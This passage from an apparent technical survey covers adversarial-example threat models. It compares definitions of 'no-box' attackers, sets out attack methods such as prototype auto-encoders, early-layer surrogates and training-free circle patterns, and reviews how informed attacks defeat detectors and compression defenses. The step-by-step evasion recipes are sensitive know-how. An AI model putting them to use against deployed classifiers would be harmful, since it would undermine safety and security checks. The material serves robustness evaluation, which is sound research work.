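A tester can easily break this rule by accident, for example by making ten versions of each image and counting a success if any version fools the target. If each version had an independent 10% chance of success, the reported rate would be 65%, though the real inflation would be smaller because versions of one image tend to succeed or fail together. The tester should specify that this attacker has ten attempts per image. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which attacks text classifiers without queries, avoids the problem by generating one sentence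 and trying it once.

### Four definitions of "no-box"

An attacker who can't send queries may still know a lot. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) assumes an attacker who never queries the target but has labeled training data and knows the features. Researchers use the term *no-box* for an attacker who lacks more than query access, but they disagree about what else she lacks. The term goes back to a 2017 paper by Chen and colleagues on a query attack called ZOO. The paper mentioned such an attacker but didn't study her in depth.

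In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) let the attacker know the target's *function class*, a set of models that includes the target, such as all networks of a certain architecture. The attacker also has a dataset similar to the target's training data, possibly from the same distribution, and can train her own classifier.

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) allows the attacker much less. She can gather only a small number of labeled images from the same domain, in the tens at most. She has no large dataset and no model trained on one.

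*Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines an attacker who can't access the target's training data or outputs and has only some samples that the target is likely to classify correctly.

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) requires the attack to be "model-free," with no substitute model and no queries, and "data-free," with no dependence on the distribution of the training data.

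| Would this attacker count as no-box? | Bose | Li | Sun | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the architecture and has 100,000 fresh samples | Yes | No | Doubtful | No |
| Has 20 images from the same domain and trains on them | Yes, if she knows the function class | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has only the image she wants to alter | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The first attacker has what Biggio and Roli call limited knowledge with surrogate data. Bose and colleagues even allow the function class to contain only the target, in which case the attacker knows the classifier completely and lacks only the ability to query it. The entry in that row is "doubtful" because the formal definition by Sun and colleagues sets no limit on the number of samples. They expect the number to be small, though, since an attacker with as much data as the defender could build a close copy of the target.

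Zhang and colleagues say that Li and colleagues' attack is no-box only in "a loose sense," because it trains a substitute model on collected images. They argue that even a few images may be impossible to get in some security-sensitive applications, and that the attacker has to repeat the whole process for new images.

The term "data-free" can also obscure what an attacker knows. In Huan and colleagues' study, the attacker knows nothing about the target's training data but knows that its developer fine-tuned it from a public ImageNet model. When she used that same public model, her changes fooled the target on 25.91% of images on average, compared with 15.04% when she used a different one. The targets already misclassified about 12% of unaltered images, so if the 15.04% includes those errors, the attack using a different model added few new ones.

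### Training a surrogate on 20 images

A classifier trained on 20 images tends to memorize them. Li and colleagues got around this with an *auto-encoder*, a network in two parts. The encoder compresses an image into a code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Their attack works as follows:

1. The attacker takes the image she wants to disguise and collects others until she has 20 images from two classes.
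2. She picks one image from each class as its *prototype*.
3. She trains the auto-encoder to turn every image into the prototype of its class. If the classes are terriers and teapots, every terrier has to come out as the same terrier.
4. She changes her image in 200 small steps, each of which moves the auto-encoder's output away from the prototype of the right class and toward the other.
5. She takes 100 more steps that push the encoder's code further in the direction it has already moved, because changes to these intermediate values often transfer better.
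6. She submits the result to the target.

In step 3, she minimizes

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − p(yᵢ)‖²,

where xᵢ is one of her n images, yᵢ is its class and p(yᵢ) is the prototype of that class. An ordinary auto-encoder learns to reproduce its input, which it can do without telling terriers from teapots. This one has to recognize the class in order to produce the right picture. The strongest version has 20 decoders that share one encoder, each with its own pair of prototypes.

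Li and colleagues tested the attack on eight ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images. The classifiers' average accuracy on these images was 87.55% before the attack. The table shows their average accuracy afterward, so a lower figure means a better attack. The limit ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Surrogate | Training images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
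| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.29% | 81.64% |
| Ordinary auto-encoder | 20 | 57.78% | 65.13% |
| Auto-encoder trained to undo rotations | 20 | 45.35% | 53.43% |
| Prototypes, one decoder | 20 | 33.94% | 45.73% |
| Prototypes, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.26% | 43.11% |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 1.2 million | 36.26% | 39.24% |

On average, the attacker with 20 images did better at the larger limit and worse at the smaller one than an attacker whose surrogate was trained on the target's entire training set. The comparison also favors the small surrogate, because the attack on ResNet-50 apparently used 300 ordinary gradient steps without the refinement in step 5.

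They also attacked a commercial service from Clarifai that recognizes celebrities. Each surrogate learned from ten photographs of two people. The service's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40% at ε = 0.1 and to 33.67% at ε = 0.08. A surrogate trained on millions of faces lowered it to 14.29% and 21.85%, about 1 and 12 points further. Any wrong answer counted as a success in these tests. Making the service mistake one person for a specific other person would be harder.

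The limit of 0.1 is high. It equals 25.5 brightness levels out of 255, about three times the limit in the deepfake experiments of Mamede and colleagues. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can leave visible ripples in the image.

A surrogate's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well its attacks worked. The prototype model correctly classified 73.12% of new images from its two classes, and an ordinary VGG classifier 68.49%, a small difference compared with the gap in effectiveness between their attacks. The ordinary auto-encoder never learned the classes, yet attacks made with it cut the targets' accuracy by 30 points. Much of the damage must therefore come from disturbing general properties of images.

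### Attacking only the early layers

The early layers of an image network respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, which a network can learn from few images. Sun and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier on 1,000 ImageNet images and kept only its first layers. The attacker then picks a *guide image* from another class and alters her own image until these layers respond to both in much the same way.

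Her early layers still differ from the target's. To allow for this, she looks for the small disturbance that would do the most to undo her change, alters the image so that it works in spite of that disturbance, and repeats. Seven ImageNet classifiers labeled 66.99% of the test images correctly before the attacks. With ε = 0.1 and the same basic gradient method throughout, the results were:

| What the attacker uses | Accuracy afterward |
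|---|---|
| Whole network, trained on 1,000 images | 50.31% |
| Early layers only | 26.69% |
| Early layers, allowing for their errors | 17.37% |
| Whole network, trained on the full training set | 14.25% |

Having the full training set instead of 1,000 images improved the attack by only 3 points. Labels also made little difference, since a surrogate trained on 1,000 unlabeled images left the targets with 18.08% accuracy.

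Sun and colleagues also report that their attack beats the one by Li and colleagues, reducing classifiers' accuracy to 17.37% compared with 29.29%. But the figures for the older attack almost exactly match those published in 2020, which came from an easier set of images. The same seven kinds of classifier started at about 87% accuracy on that set, so the older attack left them with 34% of their original accuracy. The newer attack left them with 26%, a much smaller lead than in the raw figures. The two attacks' data requirements are also hard to compare, because one needs 20 images for each attack but new ones for each pair of classes, while the other needs 1,000 images once.

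### Drawing a pattern without training anything

Zhang and colleagues dispensed with the surrogate. An image's *high frequencies* are its fine details, such as edges and textures, and its *low frequencies* are its smooth areas and gradual changes. Their attack weakens the image's own fine detail and adds misleading detail in three steps:

1. Draw a set of concentric circles with ordinary plotting software, shrink it and repeat it in a six-by-six grid.
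2. Blur the original image, which removes its fine detail. Blur a copy of the pattern too, and subtract the copy from the pattern, which leaves only the pattern's fine detail.
3. Add the two results, then limit the change to each pixel to ε.

In symbols,

x′ = clip(x ∗ G + λ(p − p ∗ G)),

where x is the original image, p the pattern, ∗ G the blurring and λ the strength of the added detail, which they set to 1. The attacker computes no gradient and can process images as fast as she can blur them.

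| Targets | Largest change per pixel, out of 255 | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classifiers | 25.5 | 98.13% |
| The same ten | 16 | 88.67% |
| Six classifiers trained to resist attacks | 16 | 36.91% |
| Nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft | 10 | 38.85% |

The 98.13% therefore depends on allowing a large change. At 16 levels, the attack still matched the best conventional transfer attack in the comparison, which averaged 88.84% with a surrogate trained on ImageNet. The paper also tests the attack on Google's image-recognition service and shows examples of changed labels, such as a fish labeled as a reptile, but gives no success rate.

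On the eight ImageNet models that both papers tested, the average success rate was 97.8% for the drawn pattern and 68.7% for the prototype auto-encoder. The difference in images can't explain this gap, because the figure for the older attack includes images that the targets had misclassified from the start, while Zhang and colleagues used only images that every undefended target had classified correctly.

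### What a no-box attacker still knows

The attacker who draws circles has no data and no surrogate, but she still knows several things about the target:

- **The task.** The target sorts photographs by what they show, and she succeeds if it gives any wrong answer.
- **The input format.** The size of the circles suits images of 299 by 299 pixels, so unknown preprocessing could spoil the pattern.
- **What image classifiers have in common.** Networks trained on photographs rely heavily on edges and textures.

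Researchers discovered the last of these by looking inside such networks. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with the early layers of Inception-v3, which was also one of their ten targets. They chose the shape (circles, squares or diamonds), grid size and density that had the highest average success on ten undefended ImageNet models. By the standard of *ARMOR++*, choosing settings this way uses feedback from the target. Success changed little across the larger grids and denser patterns, so the tuning probably added only a few points, but a strict test would have chosen the settings using other models.

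In their test on defended classifiers, the attacker needs to know more. They enlarged the pattern because earlier work had found lower frequencies more effective against such models. They used one size for three of the classifiers and another for the other three, and an attacker could choose the right one only if she knew which kind of defense she faced.

This kind of general knowledge may not exist for other targets. Photographs share visual statistics regardless of subject, but nobody can draw a pattern that makes an arbitrary program look harmless to a malware detector. For text, *Q-FAKER* still needs a surrogate, which it trains on a different dataset from the one used to fine-tune the target.

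### No-box results from 2025 and 2026

Jalwana and colleagues asked how much earlier transfer attacks had depended on shared data. In nearly all the methods they reviewed, the surrogate and the target shared both training data and class labels. They then collected images from Flickr and Google, trained surrogates on up to 25 classes with about 1,000 images each, and attacked ImageNet models with 1,000 classes. Only Bose and colleagues' definition of no-box clearly allows an attacker to have that many images, but it also requires her to know the function class.

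| Surrogates | Classes | Fall in accuracy, web images | Fall in accuracy, target's training set and 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks | 2 | 33.63 points | |
| The same three | 14 | 40.33 points | |
| The same three | About 25 | 53.89 points | 57.80 points |
| Four networks, two of them VGG | About 25 | 57.13 points | 67.50 points |
| Four networks, two of them ResNet | About 25 | 58.11 points | 71.93 points |

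Sharing the target's data and classes added 4 to 14 points. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two, but the first three rows suggest that the number of classes matters a lot. The images the attacker collects may therefore help her partly because they reveal which distinctions the target makes.

Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, compared three no-box attacks on four face matchers, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. One attack used a prototype auto-encoder trained once on 3,854 photographs of 400 people. Another altered high frequencies without training. The third used the public model CLIP as a surrogate, so it would not count as no-box under the definitions by Li and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues.

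Hurtik and Sochor measured the matcher's similarity score between the altered photograph and the original, where 1 means identical. At ε = 0.1, similarity fell to 0.401 with the auto-encoder, 0.408 with the frequency attack and 0.636 with CLIP. The first two were also nearly tied at the smaller limits of 0.03 and 0.06. The training-free attacks' large lead on ImageNet thus didn't carry over to faces, at least against an auto-encoder trained on far more data than the original auto-encoder. Hurtik and Sochor give no success rates, which would depend on each matcher's similarity threshold.

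They then compressed the photographs to 1,024 bytes, small enough to fit in a barcode on an identity document. The table shows how much similarity each attack removed at ε = 0.06, after subtracting the loss caused by compression.

| Compression | Auto-encoder | High frequencies | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.372 | 0.368 | 0.239 |
| JPEG | 0.280 | 0.261 | 0.099 |
| JPEG 2000 | 0.116 | 0.069 | 0.021 |
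| Their own method, designed to preserve identity | 0.299 | 0.333 | 0.137 |

JPEG 2000 removed most of the attack's effect, but it was the worst of the standard formats at keeping faces recognizable. The method that best preserved faces at very small sizes also preserved much of the attack. None of the three attackers planned for compression, and without queries they could not have used the target's outputs to detect it, the way the attackers in Sitawarin and colleagues' work did.

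## Setting whether the attacker knows that a defense exists

An attacker may know every weight of a classifier without knowing that a second program, a *detector*, screens its inputs and rejects those that look tampered with. The knowledge vector does not cover defenses, so a specification has to state separately what the attacker knows about any defense.

The two-feature classifier from the first section shows how much this can matter. Its score is 3a + b − 4, and the attacker may move her input, (2, 1), by a distance of 1. Suppose that a exceeds b by at least 0.7 in ordinary inputs, and the defender adds a detector that rejects any input with a smaller difference. An attacker who knows the weights but not the detector moves to (1.05, 0.68), as before. The classifier accepts it as benign, but the detector rejects it because a exceeds b by only 0.37.

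An attacker who knows about the detector lowers a slightly less and b slightly more, to (1.17, 0.46). The classifier's score is −0.03 and a exceeds b by 0.71, so the input passes both checks. She has moved the input 0.99, still within her limit. A tester who simulated only the unaware attacker would conclude that the detector stopped the attack.

A detector has its own training data, features, algorithm and parameters, so it needs its own knowledge vector. *AuxBlocks* (2019) uses two entries, one for the original model and one for the defense. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of detectors, also lists knowledge of the classifier and of the detector separately.

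Some defenses consist of retraining the classifier, so they can't be separated from it. An attacker who has the deployed weights then has the defense too, even if she doesn't recognize it. To simulate an attacker who is unaware of such a defense, the tester gives her the weights of the earlier, undefended version and should record this in the specification.

### From unaware to fully aware

| Level | What she knows about the defense | What she can do |
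|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Nothing, not even that it exists | Attack the classifier alone |
| Aware of possible defenses | That there is some defense, perhaps with a list of candidates | Look for an input that would pass every candidate |
| Aware of the method | How the defense works and how its designer trained it, but not its parameters | Train a substitute defense and attack that |
| Fully aware | The method and the parameters | Attack the defended system directly |

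Papers often test only the two ends of this scale. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), for example, has a "static" attacker, who is unaware of any defense, and an "adaptive" one, who knows which defenses the model uses. *ATHENA* (2020) comes closer to the second level. It proposes combining many weak defenses based on input transformations. One attacker in the paper knows only that some defense protects the classifier, and another has a partial list of the transformations.

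An attacker with a list of candidate defenses can treat them as a single combined defense and try to beat them all at once, without finding out which one the defender chose. *Adversarial Example Defenses* studied such combinations and found that several weak defenses together did not make a strong one. This suggests that an attacker with a short list of weak candidates may lose little by not knowing which is in use.

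Even a fully aware attacker usually can't predict a defense's random choices. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore lists randomness as a separate item and distinguishes knowing the values the defense will draw from knowing only their distribution. A specification for a randomized defense should state which of these the attacker knows.

### Three attackers and an order of testing

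Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, made knowledge of the defense a standard part of testing. They took ten detection methods from seven recent papers and attacked them on two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the color photographs of CIFAR-10. They defined three attackers:

- The **zero-knowledge** attacker has the classifier but doesn't know that there is a detector.
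- The **perfect-knowledge** attacker knows the detection method and its parameters.
- The **limited-knowledge** attacker knows the method and how the designer trained the detector, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

Their zero-knowledge attacker is very different from Biggio and Roli's, who has only an estimate of every part of the classifier. Calling an attacker who doesn't know that a defense exists "unaware" avoids confusing the two.

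All three attackers use the same basic method. It searches for an image x′ that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class t, while staying as close as possible to the original x:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the *logit* of class i, the score that the network computes for that class before converting its scores to probabilities. The term ℓ falls as the logit of class t rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once t's logit is larger by κ. A larger κ gives an image that the network misclassifies more confidently. The constant c, which the attack finds by trial, balances reducing ℓ against keeping the change to the image small.

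This search has no fixed limit on distance, so it can nearly always succeed by changing the image more. Carlini and Wagner therefore judge a defense mainly by how much it increases the average distance, or *distortion*, of successful attacks.

They recommend testing in this order:

1. **Run a strong attack that ignores the defense.** If the detector misses it, the defense has failed, because an informed attacker could run the same attack.
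2. **If the detector holds, run a fully informed attack.** A detector that withstands the best possible attack of this kind will also withstand attackers who know less.
3. **Test the partly informed attacker only if the unaware attack failed and the fully informed one succeeded.** In every other case, the earlier tests have already settled the answer. Here they leave open whether keeping the detector's parameters secret would protect it.

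The attack in step 1 has to be strong because detectors often catch weak ones. A detector by Metzen and colleagues, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of attacks made with two simple methods. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of attacks made with their own method and also flagged 28% of natural images.

### Two detectors that caught nearly every unaware attack

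Grosse and colleagues proposed training a classifier, attacking it to produce altered images, and then retraining it with one extra class for those images. For MNIST, the network learns the ten digits and an eleventh class meaning "adversarial." Gong and colleagues kept the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to tell natural images from altered ones.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt both and tested them on MNIST:

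| Detector | Unaware attacks caught | Success of informed attacks | Mean distortion, undefended | Mean distortion, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | 98.5% | 100% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Gong | 98% | 100% | 2.05 | 2.31 |

Grosse's network also correctly classified half of the remaining 1.5%, so fewer than 1% of attacks worked when the attacker didn't know about the defense. Once the attacker knew about it, every attack worked, with only 10% more distortion for Grosse's detector and 13% more for Gong's.

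The informed attack on Grosse's detector needed no new method. The retrained network is an ordinary classifier with eleven classes, so an attacker who finds an input that it classifies as a wrong digit has also avoided the eleventh class.

Gong's detector is a separate network, so the attacker has to fool two models with one image. Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single function G. For the N ordinary classes, G uses the classifier's logits unchanged. It adds one more class with the score

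G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ,

where Z_F are the classifier's logits and Z_D is the detector's output, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 10, for the digit 7. If Z_D is 0.5, the extra class scores 15 and wins, so G returns "adversarial." If Z_D is −0.2, the extra class scores 8 and G returns 7. As long as the highest logit is positive, any image that G assigns to a digit has passed the detector. The attacker can therefore run her usual attack on G as if it were one network.

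The multiplication keeps the extra score on the same scale as the logits. If the two scores differed by several orders of magnitude, no value of c would balance the terms in the search, and the attack would fail for a reason unrelated to the detector's strength.

An attacker can also combine the two goals by adding them. To attack a detector that flags images in sparsely populated regions of the classifier's last hidden layer, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density to the loss. Researchers still test defenses against informed attackers this way. In *USAD* (2026), which proposes a statistical detector, the attacker maximizes the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, which rewards her for causing errors and penalizes her for inputs that look unusual.

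### Knowing the method but not the parameters

Both detectors caught the unaware attack but failed against the informed one, so a partly informed attacker was worth testing under the rule set by Carlini and Wagner. They split the training data in half, trained one network with Grosse's defense on each half, and gave the attacker full access to one of them. The attacker created adversarial examples against that network and submitted them to the other.

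| Network attacked | Success rate | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 5.1 |
| With Grosse's defense | 98% | 5.3 |

The distortion of 5.3 is more than twice the 2.26 that the fully informed attacker needed. But the defense accounts for only 4% of it, because an attacker who lacks the weights has to make larger changes even when there is no defense. A tester who compared 5.3 with 2.05, the distortion needed when the weights are known and there is no defense, would have credited the detector with protection that came from hiding the classifier. Carlini and Wagner avoided this mistake by also measuring the distortion needed against an undefended network whose weights were hidden. They report that Gong's detector gave identical results.

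The attacker who targeted the detector by Metzen and colleagues had the classifier and lacked only the detector. Images that the classifier misclassified with low confidence got past the detector 84% of the time. Raising the classifier's confidence increased this to 98% and added 28% to the distortion. The density detector gave even less protection, since an attacker who built her own density estimate from 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, succeeded with no additional distortion.

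### Results for all ten detectors

| Detection method | Unaware attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | 98.5% caught on MNIST | Distortion up 10% |
| Separate network (Gong) | 98% caught on MNIST | Distortion up 13% |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | 81% caught, with 28% false alarms | Distortion up 34%, still invisible |
| Principal components of the image (Hendrycks) | Caught on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
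| Classifier limited to main components (Bhagoji) | Not reported | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers (Li) | 62% caught at the first stage on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Not reported |
| Statistical test on sets of images (Grosse) | Not caught | Not reported |
| Density in the last hidden layer (Feinman) | Caught on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Distortion on MNIST up from 2.05 to 3.81 |
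| Disagreement under random changes to the network (Feinman) | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; distortion up from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and fivefold on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image (Li) | 80% of low-confidence attacks undone | No increase in distortion |

Carlini and Wagner report that six of the ten defenses did much worse than their designers had believed, even against attackers who were unaware of the defense. Against attackers who knew about the defense, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the altered images remained indistinguishable from the originals for every defense.

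The Hendrycks detector shows how knowing about a defense can help an attacker. It measures how much an image uses the later *principal components*, directions in which natural images hardly vary. This worked on MNIST because nearly all natural digits have a black border, while an ordinary attack lightens the border pixels slightly. An attacker who knows what the detector measures can confine her changes to the earlier components, even without knowing the detector's parameters.

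The detector based on random changes was the only one that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. It runs the image through the network 30 times, switching off random units each time, and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. The attacker knows the method and the weights but not which units will be off, so she has to find an image that works against many versions of the network at once. This is similar to attacking a network whose weights she lacks, so hiding the weights as well gained the defender little. The partly informed attacker, who lacks the weights, still succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion.

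### Attacks that are informed but weak

An attacker who knows everything about a defense can still use that knowledge badly. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the randomized detector used a combined function like G, and the detector caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. They traced the failure to the detector's uncertainty score, which was on the wrong scale for the search because it is computed from probabilities rather than logits. They then averaged the attack's loss over several fixed versions of the network, and 98% of attacks succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the defense was fairly good.

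Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses tested against attackers who knew about the defense rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed such tests, and found stronger attacks against every one.

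One of the thirteen, Mixup Inference, blends the input with other randomly chosen images and averages the network's outputs over the blends. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| No defense in place | 42.5% |
| Defense in place, unaware attacker | 63.4% |
| Defense in place, informed attack by its designers | About 57% |
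| Defense in place, informed attack by Tramèr and colleagues | 43.9% |

The designers had run several separate attacks on an image and averaged the resulting changes. Each attack was weak, so the average was too. Tramèr and colleagues included the defense's blending in the attack and averaged over the blends at every step, which gave the search a reliable direction. Their attack removed almost all of the defense's apparent benefit. A paper should therefore explain how the attack uses what the attacker knows, in addition to stating that the attacker is "fully aware".

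Detectors remain much weaker against informed attackers. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four standard detectors on three image datasets, aiming each attack at the detector's own score. Between 97% and 100% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. They then trained a second network, a verifier, which rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's answer. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, 51% to 57% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. Most of the improvement came from training the verifier on informed attacks. In a test on CIFAR-10, removing that training raised the share that got past the verifier from 53.8% to 99.8%.

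The verifier did worse against changes limited to a straight-line length of 3.0 than against changes limited at each pixel. About 95% of successful attacks got past it on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house numbers, but only 37.6% did on STL-10, which has larger photographs. The size of the limits probably explains part of the difference. CIFAR-10 and SVHN use color images of 32 by 32 pixels, where changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 allows a much bigger change. At STL-10's native size of 96 by 96 pixels, the same per-pixel change has a length of 5.2, so 3.0 is the tighter limit.

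### Compression as a defense

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, studied a defense that cleans images instead of rejecting them. The system compresses each image, reconstructs it and classifies the reconstruction, in the hope that compression discards the attacker's changes. Their three attackers all have the classifier and differ only in their access to the defense:

- The **black-box** attacker doesn't know that the defense exists. She uses the gradient of the classifier alone.
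- The **gray-box** attacker knows about the defense and can run images through it, but can't compute its gradient.
- The **white-box** attacker has complete access, including the gradient of the whole system.

Here, "black-box" means only that the attacker is unaware of the defense. She can still have the classifier's gradient, and most other papers would not call an attacker with that access black-box.

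The gray-box attacker must approximate the missing gradient. In the more effective of two methods, she trains a network to imitate the compression step, then uses the real defense to compute each output and the imitation to compute each gradient. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 4/255. All the compression systems except JPEG are based on neural networks.

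| Compression | No attack | Unaware (black-box) | Imitated gradient (gray-box) | True gradient (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% | 8.7% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 58.8% | 18.0% | 16.4% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 24.0% | 11.8% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 29.0% | 16.3% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 47.6% | 35.9% |

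For every system except Hyperprior, the unaware attack lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Informed attackers did far more damage to all of these systems, which would have looked like excellent defenses in a test that used only the unaware attack.

Hyperprior reverses the expected order. The white-box attack had no effect, the unaware attack removed 30 points, and the gray-box attack left almost nothing. The cause is *gradient masking*, in which the system's true gradient exists but gives the attacker no useful direction. When Räber and colleagues replaced this gradient with random numbers, the attack did about equally well.

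This result shows a weakness in Carlini and Wagner's order of testing, because a tester who saw the white-box attack fail would have skipped the partly informed attacker and declared Hyperprior safe. As in the wine experiment, the attacker with more knowledge did worse only because she did not use the best attack available to her. A fully informed attacker can also ignore the gradient and use an imitation, or even run the unaware attack, so her result should be the lowest accuracy that any of these attacks achieves, which is 1.0% for Hyperprior.

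Räber and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated JPEG compression 50 times. An attack that computed gradients through all 50 rounds left 67.9% accuracy at a limit of 8/255. Against the same defense, an attack that computed gradients through only one round left 7.1%.

### How realism affected the attacks

Compression systems differ in *realism*, which is how closely their reconstructions as a group resemble natural images. Realism is separate from *distortion*, which in compression means the difference between a reconstruction and its original. For example, after discarding the texture of a tree's leaves, a realistic system will generate a plausible new texture, while an unrealistic one may leave a blur.

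CRDR and another system, MRIC, have an adjustable level of realism, so Räber and colleagues could vary it within the same system. Against the strongest attack they tried on each version at 4/255, high realism raised accuracy from 16.3% to 34.5% with CRDR and from 26.7% to 39.0% with MRIC. They suggest that invented details obscure the attacker's changes and that realistic images are closer to the classifier's training data.

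Part of this gain is unrelated to attacks, because high realism also raised CRDR's accuracy on unaltered images from 46.0% to 61.7%. Adjusting for this difference makes the advantage of high realism smaller but does not eliminate it. Under attack, CRDR kept 56% of its accuracy on unaltered images with high realism and 35% with low realism.

The main tests gave most attacks only 10 steps. On a sample of 5,000 images, Räber and colleagues ran the white-box attack for longer:

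| Steps | CRDR, low realism, 4/255 | CRDR, high realism, 4/255 | CRDR, high realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

Realism still helped after 400 attack steps, but accuracy at 4/255 was little more than half of what it had been after 10 steps. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes attacks truly harder and does not merely mask gradients, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. Raising the realism did not make CRDR's loss surface rougher, but they acknowledge that the system masks gradients to some extent at either setting, so a better attack might lower accuracy further.

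Compression also failed to improve classifiers that were already hard to attack. Adding high-realism CRDR to eleven of the most robust ImageNet models available lowered the accuracy of every one, with and without an attack.

### "Adaptive" and "naive" attackers

Researchers disagree about whether to assume that an attacker knows about the defense. *DAFAR* (2021) concentrates on an attacker who has the classifier but is unaware of the defense, and calls her "gray-box." It argues that attackers can rarely learn everything about real products, because these are packaged and confidential. That is a reason to doubt that an attacker knows the defense's parameters, but it doesn't show that she is unaware of the defense. If she can query the whole system, she may learn that a defense exists when an input is rejected.

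*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the details of the detector, because of Kerckhoffs' principle and because the code is often public or can be obtained in other ways.

In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) object to the usual terms for attackers who know about a defense. They point out that in computer security, attackers are assumed by default to know the defenses, so an attacker who does needs no special name. They call an attacker who doesn't "naïve." They reserve "adaptive" for an attacker who uses the target's earlier responses to choose her next inputs, and consider it a misuse to apply the word to anyone who merely knows about the defense.

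The two meanings of "adaptive" can give opposite answers:

| Attacker | Adaptive in most machine learning papers? | Adaptive for Duddu and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Studies the detector, prepares one image offline and submits it | Yes | No |
| Has never heard of the detector, but adjusts her image after each answer | No | Yes |

The attacker in the bottom row may still get past the detector. If her queries go through the complete system, the answers reflect the defense as well as the classifier, so her search can adapt to a detector she doesn't know about. Her search can't adapt this way if she queries only the classifier. A specification that allows queries should therefore also state whether the answers come from the defended system.

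It makes sense to assume by default that the attacker knows about the defense, so that anyone who assumes otherwise has to justify it. An unaware attacker can still be a deliberate choice. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), a study of attacks on training data, assumes an attacker who knows the data, features, model and objective function but not the defense. The study aims to show that one general attack can get past several defenses, which it could not do if the attack were tailored to each. It describes the attacker as having "limited knowledge" because she doesn't know the defense, although she knows nearly everything about the model.

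### What an unaware test is still good for

Tramèr and colleagues consider resistance to unaware attackers easy to achieve and recommend putting such results in an appendix. Testing against unaware attackers is still a quick way to reject a bad defense. Three of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaluated missed so many unaware attacks, or raised so many false alarms, that a tester would have little reason to build an informed attack against them.

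Testing an attacker who is unaware of the defense also helps check the test of an informed one. Knowing about the defense should make an attack substantially stronger, so if the informed attack does only about as well as the unaware one, or worse, it is probably badly designed. Tramèr and colleagues first suspected a problem with the tests of Mixup Inference because the two attacks gave very similar results on one model.

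## Measuring what each piece of knowledge is worth

A specification lists what an attacker knows, but not how much each item helps her. A tester can measure this by giving the attacker every item, then taking items away and recording how much worse the attack does.

### The test procedure

1. **Fix the goal and the limit on changes.** Every attacker in the test aims for the same kind of error and may change the input by the same amount.
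2. **Run a fully informed attack.** This is the baseline. If it fails on many inputs, try stronger attacks before going on.
3. **Take away only the weights.** Train a copy of the target with the same data, features and algorithm but a new random start, and attack the target through the copy.
4. **Take away one more piece at a time.** Replace it with what the attacker would have instead, such as data of her own, and train a new surrogate.
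5. **Take away several pieces together.**
6. **Record success on both the surrogate and the target.** Do this in every setting and for several surrogates.

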